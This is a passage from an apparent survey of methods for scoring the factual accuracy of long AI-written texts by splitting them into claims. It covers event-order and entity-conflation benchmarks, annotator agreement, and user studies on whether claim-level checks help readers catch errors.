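Chiang and Lee's version of the score, D-FActScore, adds two steps. It first groups the subclaims by person, as a reader with no other knowledge would understand the text. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the group against that page alone. The Hanley biography reads as an account of one man, so its subclaims form one group. If the swimmer's page fits best, the date of death fails the check.

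If a text makes clear that it is about two people, there are two groups and neither loses points. ChatGPT made this clear for most of the names. On average, it wrote 2.2 separate biographies from information about 2.3 people, while Llama combined information about 1.7 people into a single biography.

Annotators scored 100 texts from each of three models, and an automatic version of the method scored the same texts.

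| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 95.8% | 88.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 95.3% | 86.4% |

The human scores put Llama ahead of Tulu on FActScore but behind it on D-FActScore. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which keeps each claim accurate, but it was worse at keeping facts about different people separate. The automatic method ranked the two models in the same order on D-FActScore but understated much of the problem. Llama's score dropped 16 points from FActScore to D-FActScore with human annotators, but only 9 with the automatic method. Across all 500 names, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored less than half a point higher than the 13-billion version on the automatic D-FActScore.

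Grouping claims by person works because it gives the verifier information that a single subclaim lacks. Adding context to each claim can do the same if the context identifies the right person, but here the text itself mixed up different people. D-FActScore checks whether one person could fit all the grouped claims, without determining which person each claim was about.

The score is still an average, though. A biography of John Hemming that mixed facts about three men scored 71%. A text that took half its facts from each of two people would score about 50%, the same as a text about one person with half its facts wrong. A reader might treat these two texts very differently, since separating the two lives would repair the first but not the second. The method also relies on Wikipedia having a separate page for each person. On the open web, a system would first have to work out which pages were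 about the same person, a problem Chiang and Lee leave to later work.

### True events in a false order

A false story doesn't need a mistaken identity. Suppose that the following happened at a company:

1. In March, an inspector warned the manager about faulty wiring in a factory.
2. In May, the factory burned down.
3. In June, the manager replaced the wiring in the company's other factories.

A model writes, "The factory burned down. An inspector warned the manager about faulty wiring, and the manager replaced it in the company's other factories." This implies that the manager acted responsibly as soon as he heard of the danger, but he had known about it for two months before the fire. The text splits into three subclaims, about the fire, the warning and the replacement, and it scores 100% because all three are true.

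A better verifier would not help, because an honest report that put the warning first would give the same three subclaims as the misleading one. A verifier that checks them one at a time gets the same input for both texts, so it has no basis for different verdicts. The average, the minimum and the strict rule all ignore the order of the subclaims, so both texts must get the same score.

The argument works only if the two lists are identical. If the text said that the inspector gave the warning "after the fire", a decomposer could keep those words in a subclaim, and a verifier could reject it. Dates would also expose the problem, so a misleading text is harder to catch without them.

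Requiring subclaims to be faithful can make the problem worse. The text about the factory never states that the warning came after the fire, but readers assume it did because people normally tell events in order. A strictly faithful list of subclaims would leave out the one false idea that readers take away.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built MontageLie, a benchmark of texts that mislead by presenting true events in the wrong order. They started with 1,303 accurate summaries of television episodes and passages from books. GPT-4o mini listed the events in each summary in chronological order. The researchers shuffled the list, and GPT-4o mini wrote a new account one event at a time, treating each event as the next thing that happened. In one example, a man's violence leads to a break-up, and the woman then goes out with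 someone else. The false version puts her outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

Each summary has four false versions, which differ in how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. The easiest version to detect reverses 80% to 90% of the pairs, and the hardest reverses 5% to 15%. Two annotators checked 200 of these versions and judged that at least 96% at each difficulty level changed the meaning of the original. They found almost no added, missing or altered events. The benchmark also includes versions of every text rewritten with devices such as flashbacks, because a true account doesn't have to mention events in the order they happened.

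The table gives the chance that a method scores a true text above a false one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Easiest | Medium | Hard | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o mini | 50.9% | 51.1% | 50.2% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5% | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.8% | 65.8% | 63.1% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, whole text | 68.8% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
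| DoveScore, with GPT-4o mini | 69.1% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore does no better than guessing, as expected. AlignScore does slightly better, perhaps because a whole sentence sometimes contains two events and the link between them. GPT-4o mini scores 14 points higher when it is shown the whole text than when it is used in FActScore, so splitting removed most of the information the model could have used to detect the lie in this test.

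### Checking order, cause and reasoning

DoveScore, the last row of the table, is Zheng and colleagues' attempt to keep the benefits of splitting while also checking order. It separates descriptions, such as the number of hearts an octopus has, from events. It verifies each item, then lists the true events twice, once in the order given by the source and once in the order given by the text. The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs that the two lists put in opposite orders. The full formula is:

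DoveScore = a × E × O + (1 − a) × D

Here, a is the share of items that are events, E is the share of events that are true, O is the order score, and D is the share of descriptions that are true.

In the factory example, one of the three pairs is in the wrong order, so O is 0.67 and the text scores 67% instead of 100%. If the same two events were next to each other in an account of ten events, and only they were swapped, one of the 45 pairs would be reversed and the text would score 98%. The reader would be just as misled about the manager, but the error would again barely lower the average. A system could instead report each reversed pair, or apply a strict rule to order as well as to facts.

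A different weakness in the benchmark results is that GPT-4o mini evidently made many mistakes in identifying, checking or sorting events. Without these mistakes, DoveScore would score every true text at 100% and every false one lower, so it would always tell them apart. It did so 65% of the time, and only 58% on the hardest texts, where the whole-text methods did slightly better. Zheng and colleagues say sorting most needs improvement.

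DoveScore's clearest advantage is over other methods that split the text. It beats FActScore by nearly 15 points but beats GPT-4o mini reading the whole text by only one point. Unlike a single verdict, it can also show which facts failed and which events are out of order. Current frontier models would probably do much better at both tasks, as GPT-4o mini is small and old by late 2026 standards. They would still score no better than chance with FActScore's method if the true and false texts produced the same subclaims.

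Checking the order of events does not show whether one caused the other. If the manager sold his shares in April, after the warning but for unrelated reasons, the sentence "The manager sold his shares because of the inspector's warning" would still get full marks from DoveScore, because both events are true and in the right order. Chiang and Lee give the example of a text claiming that Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. They acknowledge that D-FActScore cannot detect the false "because".

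The obvious fix is to make the causal link a separate subclaim, so that a verifier can look for evidence that the warning led to the sale. That evidence is harder to find than evidence of either event, because sources often report what happened without explaining why. A careless verifier might find both events in one article and accept the link. Even if the verifier rejected the link, averaging would give the sentence two-thirds credit for the two events, so the strict rule would be needed to fail it.

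The number of possible links also grows quickly with the number of events. If ten events have a clear order in time, nine comparisons are enough, each between one event and the next. Checking for causes could involve all 45 pairs, because any earlier event might have caused any later one. A practical system would probably check only the causes a text states and the few others that readers are most likely to infer.

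Arguments raise a similar problem. Suppose a text says, "Every mayor of the town has lived there. Ada Lovell lived in the town. Therefore, she was mayor." If Lovell was mayor, all three statements are true and the text scores 100%, although the conclusion doesn't follow. To catch the mistake, the verifier has to be given the conclusion together with its premises, and check both whether the conclusion is true and whether the premises justify it.

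Judging steps this way could also help readers find where an argument first goes wrong. Suppose a report gets a company's revenue wrong and then correctly calculates a profit margin and a tax bill from that figure. A checker that judges each number separately would mark all three false, even though the only mistake is the revenue. If it instead judged each calculation given the numbers used in it, it could report the error once and mark the other two figures as depending on it.

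The method would depend on identifying those connections correctly. A sound step will look unjustified if the decomposer leaves out a premise, and a bad step may look sound if it adds one the writer never used. Writers also make this harder by leaving out premises they expect readers to know. A biography made up of separate facts has few such connections, so checking its claims one at a time misses little. Readers of a legal analysis or an accident report, however, may most need the connections checked.

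## How splitting affects human annotators

Researchers test scores and verifiers against labels from annotators, people paid to judge whether a text is accurate. An annotator can judge a text as a whole or one subclaim at a time. The choice could change how often annotators agree, how long they take and which texts they rate as most accurate.

High agreement between annotators does not make their labels correct. Suppose two careful annotators check the invented sentence about Ada Lovell, in which only the year is wrong. Both score it 75% with the four separate facts and 60% with the cumulative list. They agree perfectly each time, so their agreement can't show which list gives the better score.

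### Judging whole summaries or single clauses

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) first surveyed 162 papers on long summaries. People had judged the summaries in only 44 of them, and in 37 of those 44 they gave a verdict on the whole summary. The study then compared labelling whole summaries with labelling their parts, using the same 120 summaries for both.

The summaries in the experiment were about 200 words long and described science fiction stories or biomedical articles. People wrote some of them, and language models of the time wrote the rest. In the first method, three annotators rated how faithful each whole summary was to its source. In the second, the researchers split each sentence at conjunctions and punctuation, and three annotators marked each clause as supported or not. A summary's score was the share of its clauses marked as supported.

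The table shows how far annotators' scores for the same summary differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

| Summaries | Whole summary rated | Clauses judged |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, less copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Judging clauses almost halved the average spread. The reduction was smallest in the third group, where the researchers stopped the models from copying six words in a row from the article. Checking a paraphrase leaves more room for judgment than checking a copied clause, which is easy to find in the source.

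Some of the gain probably comes from averaging. All three annotators gave the same verdict on 82% of the clauses about stories and 74% of those about biomedical articles, so they disagreed fairly often about single clauses. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over a whole summary, though mistakes that every annotator makes do not. If annotators mislabel 15% of clauses at random, their scores for a 25-clause summary will have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Marking clauses also avoids the problem that one person's 70 out of 100 is another person's 85.

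The comparison has some weaknesses. Different people used the two methods, and those who judged clauses also saw passages that software had highlighted in the source.

Both methods ranked the writers of the summaries in the same order. For the stories, both put the human summaries ahead of those from the two models. With only three writers in each group, two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. The smaller spread still helps researchers who test automatic metrics. On the biomedical summaries, it narrowed the uncertainty in a metric's correlation with human scores from 0.35 to 0.15.

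None of this shows that the clause labels were right. A separate test gives better evidence, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. They changed a name or added a negation in 50 clauses from story summaries and left another 50 summaries unchanged. Annotators judged 93% of the clauses correctly, but they did not judge whole summaries, so the test can't show whether splitting made them more accurate.

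Even with small pieces, the work is too hard for some annotators. In a similar test for choosing annotators, freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, while workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were right only 62% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%.

### Checking summaries for units of content

Another comparison found a larger gain in agreement, although it measured whether summaries contain the right information, not whether they are accurate. For *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) built RoSE, a collection of about 22,000 human scores for machine-written summaries. They split human-written reference summaries by hand into about 21,800 "atomic content units", each stating one fact. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test then checked whether each unit appeared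 in a machine-written summary.

Workers from the same pool also scored whole summaries of 100 news articles on a scale of 1 to 5, in three ways. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| What the workers judged | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Whether each unit appears in the summary | 0.76 |
| How similar the whole summary is to the reference | 0.27 |
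| How well the whole summary covers the article | 0.22 |
| How much they like the summary, without seeing the article | 0.35 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because both tasks compare a summary with the same reference. Agreement was far higher with units. The scores of four models show whether the verdicts also changed.

| Model | Covers the article (1–5) | Similar to the reference (1–5) | Units found |
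|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 26.8% |
| BART | 3.52 | 2.93 | 36.7% |
| BRIO | 3.49 | 3.07 | 42.9% |
| T0 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 29.5% |

GPT-3 ranks first when workers compare summaries with the article and last when they look for units. Splitting does not cause this difference, because GPT-3 also ranks last when workers compare whole summaries with the reference. All four models rank in the same order in the last two columns. As in the experiment by Krishna and colleagues, splitting made annotators more consistent without changing the ranking.

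The coverage ratings also show how whole-text judgments can go wrong. Across 12 summarization systems, including BART and BRIO, they correlated at 0.93 with ratings from workers who never saw the article, and at 0.88 with summary length. Workers may have been rewarding summaries they liked, or longer ones. A yes-or-no question about one fact leaves less room for such preferences.

However, the alpha of 0.76 measures agreement only on matching the units. Liu and colleagues wrote the units themselves, and they acknowledge that different writers would have produced different ones. They argue that comparisons between systems remain fair because every system is scored on the same units. This is reasonable for a ranking, but the scores still depend on the units. They also warn that annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong.

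### Time and cost

Splitting probably saved annotators no time and may have added some, though the comparison is rough because Krishna and colleagues did not report how long annotators took to rate whole summaries. In the test with planted errors, annotators took a median of 41 seconds per clause. At that rate, a typical story summary would take 16 minutes, assuming about ten words per clause. The instructions for rating whole biomedical summaries allowed 35 minutes for three summaries of the same article, or about 12 minutes each.

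Reading the source takes much of the annotators' time. They needed 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses of a summary, then sped up as they became familiar with the source. Highlighting likely evidence cut the time for those first clauses to 85 seconds each, but the median time across all clauses rose slightly, to 48 seconds, and accuracy was about the same.

Annotators can save time by labeling only some of the clauses. Krishna and colleagues simulated this by drawing a different random half of each summary's clauses for each annotator. They compared the resulting scores with the scores from all the clauses using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of scores put every pair of summaries in the same order. Tau was between 0.78 and 0.89, so roughly 89% to 95% of pairs kept their order.

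Labelling only a sample of the clauses increased the spread between annotators by 30% to 40%. On the biomedical summaries, labelling 30% of the clauses or fewer gave a larger spread than rating the whole summary. Sampling is also a poor way to find rare errors. If a summary contains one false clause, an annotator who sees a random half of the clauses has a 50% chance of missing it, and three annotators with independently chosen halves will all miss it one time in eight.

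Checking a text against the open web takes much longer. For *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Reddy and colleagues (2023) labelled 94 ChatGPT answers, starting from claims that ChatGPT had extracted. Annotators took 15 to 30 minutes to label an answer of 50 to 150 words when software supplied these claims and likely evidence. Without the software, a 120-word answer took about an hour and a half. Splitting explains only part of the time saved, because the software also found evidence and reduced typing.

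RoSE took the research team more than 150 hours of work, on top of the paid labelling. Researchers can reuse its units, though, to check any number of new summaries against the same reference.

### How people labelled the FActScore biographies

The human scores behind FActScore come from biographies of 183 people, written by each of three systems: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI. InstructGPT split each biography into subclaims, and annotators then revised the list. According to Lage and Ostermann, the annotators could add subclaims as well as correct them. They split subclaims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

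A second group, freelancers with fact-checking experience, used Wikipedia to label each subclaim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Min and colleagues gave them a two-hour qualification test and paid them $15 to $25 an hour. Annotation cost about $4 per biography.

Two people labelled the same subclaims for 10% of the material. They agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT's biographies, 90% for ChatGPT's and 88% for PerplexityAI's. Some of this agreement would happen by chance. If the rates cover all three labels, correcting for this using the published label shares gives agreement of about 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73, on a scale like that of alpha.

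Annotators can still disagree about a statement after splitting has isolated it. Min and colleagues examined the disagreements and found that only 21% were plain mistakes. In about 70%, annotators could reasonably differ over what a subclaim meant, whether it was subjective or how much support it needed. One such subclaim was "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor". His Wikipedia page has "inventor" in its title, but he is known for the metal detector, which Alexander Graham Bell had invented decades earlier.

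Later researchers have used these labels to test automatic checkers. Wei and colleagues, for example, compared the verdicts of their checker, SAFE, with the annotators' labels. In such a comparison, the checker and the annotators judge the same subclaims, so a high agreement rate would show that the checker judges those subclaims much as people do, but not that they were the right ones to judge. Neither the checker nor the annotator judges a false statement that the list leaves out, and both can approve a true one twice if the list repeats it.

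Disagreements between SAFE and the annotators are also hard to interpret, because SAFE searches Google and the annotators used Wikipedia. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported subclaims about little-known people and found support for three. SAFE could label such a subclaim "supported" and an annotator could label it "not supported", and both would be right about their own sources. Whoever judges the disagreements will tend to side with SAFE if they use the whole web and with the annotators if they use only Wikipedia.

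### Disagreement about what to check

Annotators who agree on how to label a list of claims may still disagree about which claims belong on it. Wang and colleagues say that what counts as an "atomic" claim is subjective. Their example is a sentence saying that Canada is a constitutional monarchy "and as such, it does not have a king". An annotator could keep it as one claim, which is false. Splitting it gives a true claim that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and a false claim that it has no king, so the sentence would score 50%. The split would also drop the faulty reasoning in "as such".

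Annotators who corrected ChatGPT's lists changed the number of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, reducing it for 48 and increasing it for 18. FActScore's annotators also merged claims more often than they split them, so people in both projects tended to prefer somewhat coarser lists than the model's. For the other 211 sentences, the corrected claims were worded very similarly to ChatGPT's. Wang and colleagues take this as high agreement between people and ChatGPT, but the annotators were working from ChatGPT's claims, and it is easier to accept a reasonable list than to write a new one.

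Annotators can disagree even about whether a sentence contains anything to check. In the study that introduced Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson had three people label 6,490 sentences from Bing Chat answers by whether they contained a factual claim. The annotators first completed two practice rounds of nine answers each, discussing their disagreements after each round.

| Round | Alpha |
|---|---|
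| First practice round | 0.44 |
| Second practice round | 0.54 |
| Main round | 0.72 |
| Main round, both annotators confident | 0.86 |

The rise suggests that training helped, although each round used different answers, and some may have been easier than others. But training teaches people to apply a particular definition. The guidelines classify basketball being "an important part of many people's lives" as an opinion. Another researcher might call it a factual claim because a survey could test it. Annotators trained on that researcher's definition could reach the same alpha with different labels.

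Annotators can agree only modestly even when they are given the same claims to judge. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, used Claimify to extract 560 claims from AI-written answers about news stories. Four freelancers and one of the researchers then judged whether news articles supported each claim. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.49 overall, 0.68 on the 56% of claims where nobody reported being unsure, and 0.38 on the rest.

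The claims in *VeriTrail* were short, as RoSE's units were, but annotators agreed much less. Finding a fact in a summary of about 60 words is easier than deciding whether nine or ten articles "strongly imply" it. The freelancers were also instructed to divide each claim into parts. One example, that India overtook China as the most populous country as of 2021, has three parts: India became the most populous, this happened as of 2021, and China was the most populous before. An annotator who overlooks one part may reach a different verdict from one who checks all three.

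Metropolitansky and Larson found that some disagreements came from mistakes and others from reasonable differences in interpretation. They used the majority's label for 81% of claims and the researcher's for the rest, in some cases because the freelancers did not have all the relevant articles. They suggest that future studies also record how many annotators gave each verdict, to distinguish a claim that three people accept and two reject from one that all five accept.

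Wang and colleagues instead had pairs of annotators discuss their differences until they agreed, brought in a third person if necessary, and discarded cases that remained unresolved. This gives each remaining claim a single label but hides how much the annotators disagreed at first. Even after searching by hand, they could not determine whether 30 of the 661 claims worth checking were true, and they judged another 159 false. The answers' combined precision is 71% if the 30 count as unsupported and 75% if they are left out.

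### Human labels that start from a model's list

Researchers need human labels to test a splitting method, but the people who made those labels often started from a model's split, which makes the test circular. Jiang and colleagues call these model-made lists "biasing" and give this as one reason for not testing Core, their filter for trivial and repeated subclaims, against human scores. They add that in other cases annotators had only vague instructions about what to label.

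FActScore's validation shows how comparing automatic scores with human ones can become circular. Min and colleagues report that their automatic score differs from the human score by less than 2%, but both scores started from the claims InstructGPT produced when it split the text. Annotators revised those claims for the human score, while the automatic score used them unrevised.

Suppose InstructGPT had left "food critic" out of its list for the Babbage biography, and the annotators had not noticed. The human score would be 4 out of 6, or 67%, instead of 57%. An automatic verifier that judged the same six subclaims correctly would also give 67%. The two scores would match, but neither would count the "food critic" error.

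The annotators often corrected the model's lists, which weakens this effect, but it is unclear how much of the model's influence remains. Researchers could measure it by asking a second group to split the same biographies without seeing the model's list, then comparing the scores.

Making the units without a model avoids its influence but still involves choices. Krishna and colleagues split sentences by a fixed rule, which cuts at a conjunction whether or not it separates two facts. Liu and colleagues wrote their units by hand, so the units depend on who wrote them.

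A fairer test of a decomposer would use labels that exist before anyone splits the text. Annotators could mark every error in the original biography, and researchers could then check whether each one appears in the decomposer's list of claims. Researchers could also plant errors, as Krishna and colleagues did. They would then know where the errors are without relying on annotators, but a swapped name or an added "not" may be easier to spot than the mistakes language models make on their own.

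## User studies: whether smaller pieces help readers find errors

Researchers could also use planted errors to test whether splitting helps ordinary readers. They would give some people an AI-written answer as continuous text and others the same answer as a list of claims, then count the errors each group found. A literature search found no experiment that does this. The closest studies either change several things at once or measure how much people trust an answer, which can change without people getting better at finding errors.

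### Two studies that showed people separate claims

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether smaller pieces help readers find errors. In the study, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, based on the same four papers about Mars exploration. While editing, they could ask a chatbot about the papers. For one draft, clicking on a sentence in the chatbot's answer showed its source passage. For the other, the interface marked separate claims within the answer and matched them with claims from the papers.

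| Measure | Source passages | Matched claims |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited draft to the original (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Only the differences in trust and usability were statistically significant. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that the matched claims made people more cautious without changing how much they relied on the draft.

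The red cards in the claim interface, rather than the split, may have lowered trust. These cards showed relevant claims that were in the papers but missing from the answer. A short answer about four papers will usually leave something out, so people probably saw red cards beside answers that contained no mistakes.

The editing result is weak evidence against splitting, because the interface split the chatbot's answers, not the draft people were editing. The measure also counts changed words, so correcting a wrong crew size would barely affect it, even if that were the most useful edit. Delays may also have discouraged people. A new question took about 90 seconds to answer, mostly because the system had to split the answer and match its claims.

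Separate claims had the opposite effect on trust in a 2026 randomized trial by Adams, Marx and colleagues, in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings for AI treatment recommendations. Splitting the recommendations into claims linked to medical guidelines raised the share of clinicians expressing trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect was 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of explaining a recommendation. Six of the researchers had helped to develop this approach in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025).

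If nearly all the recommendations were sound, the clinicians were far too sceptical at the start and their increased trust was an improvement, but if half were dangerous, the trial made them too trusting. The trust ratings don't show how often anyone accepted a bad recommendation, and they can't separate the effect of splitting from that of the guideline links. Those links may also explain why trust rose in this trial but fell in *PaperTrail*, where people saw a list of omissions instead.

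### Scores and colours shown to readers

Some tools keep the answer whole and colour its parts. *FACTS & EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes one that splits a text into claims, searches the web for evidence on each and calculates the share of the evidence that supports them. It colours a sentence red if its score is below 0.3, orange from 0.3 to 0.6 and green at 0.6 or above. Readers can open a panel to see the claims in a sentence, the evidence and a model's reasons for each verdict. They can also exclude a type of source, such as blogs, and the tool recalculates the score.

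The colours can hide an error that the tool has found. Suppose it splits the sentence about Ada Lovell into four facts and finds three pieces of evidence about each. All nine pieces about the three true facts support them, but none of the three about the year supports it. The score is 9/12, or 75%, so the sentence is green. The panel would show the problem with the year, but a reader has little reason to open it for a green sentence. Colouring each sentence by its least supported claim would avoid this.

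Boonsanong and colleagues tested the tool's verdicts against labelled text but did not test the tool with readers. Of the 30 wrong predictions they examined, 16 were caused by poor evidence, 8 by a faulty claim, and 6 by a misjudgment of the evidence. A reader who sees only a colour cannot tell these mistakes apart from a real error in the text.

In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) showed people answers with words or phrases coloured on a scale from red to green. People trusted answers more and felt they were easier to check when every phrase was coloured by its score than when the text was plain. Checking may have felt easier because people did it well or because they did less of it, so this result doesn't show whether they found more errors.

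The largest experiment used one indicator for the whole answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults an example of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a label for high or low confidence, a percentage or icons for sources, and others saw no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how accurate people thought the answer was and how much they trusted the chatbot, but the effects on trust disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

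Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight users suggest that a percentage is easy to misread. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. Factual precision is closest to the share that is accurate. If an answer makes 20 claims and scores 85%, three of its claims lack support. A reader who takes 85% as the chance that the whole answer is right would probably accept it without looking for those three.

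### Passages, explanations and highlights

Better evidence on finding errors comes from experiments that changed the help people received without splitting the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science news articles. The answers covered points such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% were plausible but false answers that the researchers had asked a model to write.

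One group could read the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

| Help provided | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

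The times cover only answers that people judged correctly. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

Showing people passages cut their checking time by 28% with little change in accuracy. Explanations saved more time, but people who saw them caught far fewer errors. They also rejected fewer right answers, so the explanations seem to have made them more willing to accept whatever they were judging. This problem is largely hidden in overall accuracy, which did not differ between the groups by a statistically significant amount.

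The experiment probably overstates the harm from a checker that tries to find errors, which would support fewer wrong answers. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked that AI to justify why the answer was appropriate. It sometimes disagreed with the answer despite this instruction. Participants who saw explanations also had no access to the article, so they could not check what the AI told them.

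People in all three groups judged short answers, such as the location of a study, about equally accurately. For lists and summaries, people with explanations were significantly less accurate than those with the article and accepted many more answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may accept an answer to avoid the effort of checking it.

Earlier research suggests a similar risk. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023) compared explanations with retrieved passages for checking claims. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources that people could check reduced their reliance on wrong answers.

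Highlighting can have a similar effect to explanations, even when the text stays the same. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had a model mark the key facts in a question and the places where its answer used them. They then removed the highlights to make a plain version of each answer. Each of 63 students saw either the highlighted or the plain version and judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer.

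| Version | Seconds per answer | Accuracy on right answers | Accuracy on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 47.3 | 84.5% | 54.8% |
| Plain | 62.4 | 78.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights cut checking time by 24%, but students who saw them accepted 45% of the wrong answers, while those who saw the plain version accepted 28%. Given how much the students varied, the higher acceptance of wrong answers is probably not due to chance, though the improvement on right answers could easily be.

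Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. The study's figures support this if fewer than about 25% of answers are wrong. If 10% are wrong, students would judge 82% of answers correctly with highlights and 78% without. But someone who accepted every answer without reading it would judge 90% correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether people can find errors.

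Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. If a display makes readers more suspicious of everything, they will catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

Showing readers detailed reasoning doesn't always help either. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. Zhu and colleagues then used language models as judges to test changes to the reasoning. Rewording it without adding information didn't help the judges catch errors, but adding the results of an outside fact-check did.

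If human readers respond as the models did, splitting a text without adding evidence or verdicts might do little to help them find errors. But the models' judgments agreed only moderately with the students', and a list may direct people's attention differently from a model's.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) offers some evidence that presentation affects how well people find errors. For most of nine types of error, people checking a model's reasoning were somewhat more accurate with interactive formats than with ordinary text. But the differences between formats were not statistically significant for any single type, and interactive formats change much more than how finely a text is split.

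### How splitting could help or hide errors

The simplest argument for splitting is that it makes readers pay attention to each detail. Someone reading a biography for its story may pass over a wrong birth year, but would have to judge "Ada Lovell was born in 1902" if it stood on its own line. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people were less accurate on lists and summaries than on short answers, which leaves room for improvement, but the researchers did not split the longer answers. Annotators have caught most errors planted in separate clauses, but no comparison group read the whole texts. The effect of splitting on attention is therefore untested.

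Splitting could also make evidence easier to find. People worked faster with passages, which partly supports this idea, but Irons and colleagues matched the passages to whole answers rather than to individual claims. For lists and summaries, people with passages were somewhat less accurate than people with the full article, though the difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may not cover every item in a long list of threats to an animal. Separate passages for each threat might, but none of these studies tried this.

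One argument against splitting a text into claims is that the list may omit false claims, which a reader who checks only the list will miss. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked articles based on data, using software that suggested claims and let them add their own. They highlighted 161 claims, 73 of which they added by hand. Two people investigated only the software's suggestions and gave four verdicts each, the fewest of anyone. Most people looked beyond the list, but the study had no group without suggestions, so it can't show whether the list made them search less.

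A row of ticks could also persuade readers that no more checking is necessary. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said a high confidence rating had this effect on her, because she took it to mean that the AI had already verified the answer. The experiments with explanations and highlights show that this kind of over-reliance is a risk, but none of them tested ticks beside separate claims, so we don't know how large the risk is for claim-level verdicts.

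Over-reliance would not necessarily make ticks harmful. Let v be the share of false claims that the verifier flags, a the share of flagged errors that readers then recognize as errors, and t the share of wrongly ticked errors that readers still catch. The share of errors caught is

D = v × a + (1 − v) × t

Suppose readers catch 60% of errors without a verifier's verdicts, and that with verdicts they catch 90% of the errors it flags but only 20% of those it wrongly marks as true. If the verifier flags 80% of false claims, readers catch 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%, of errors, so they do better with verdicts even though they rely on them too much. They do worse if the verifier flags fewer than about 57% of false claims.

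The same readers could do much worse on errors in how claims relate, such as two true events given in the wrong order. A verifier that checks claims one at a time flags none of these errors, so v is zero. If ticks beside the two events make readers equally careless about the order, they will catch 20% of such errors instead of 60%. A good verifier could therefore help readers catch wrong dates and names but make them less likely to notice a misleading story. These numbers are invented, and no user study in this group measured the effect.

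Readers might avoid the problem by reading the claims alongside the original text. *PaperTrail* kept the chatbot's answer on screen, but when someone clicked on a claim, the interface greyed out everything except that claim and its supporting evidence. This helps a reader concentrate on one claim but makes it harder to compare with the text around it. Such comparisons can matter because, according to Martin-Boyle and colleagues, Kim and colleagues' experiment showed that inconsistencies within an answer are a separate sign that it is unreliable. A list could move two contradictory claims closer together or further apart, and the effect on readers is untested.

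### An experiment that could separate these effects

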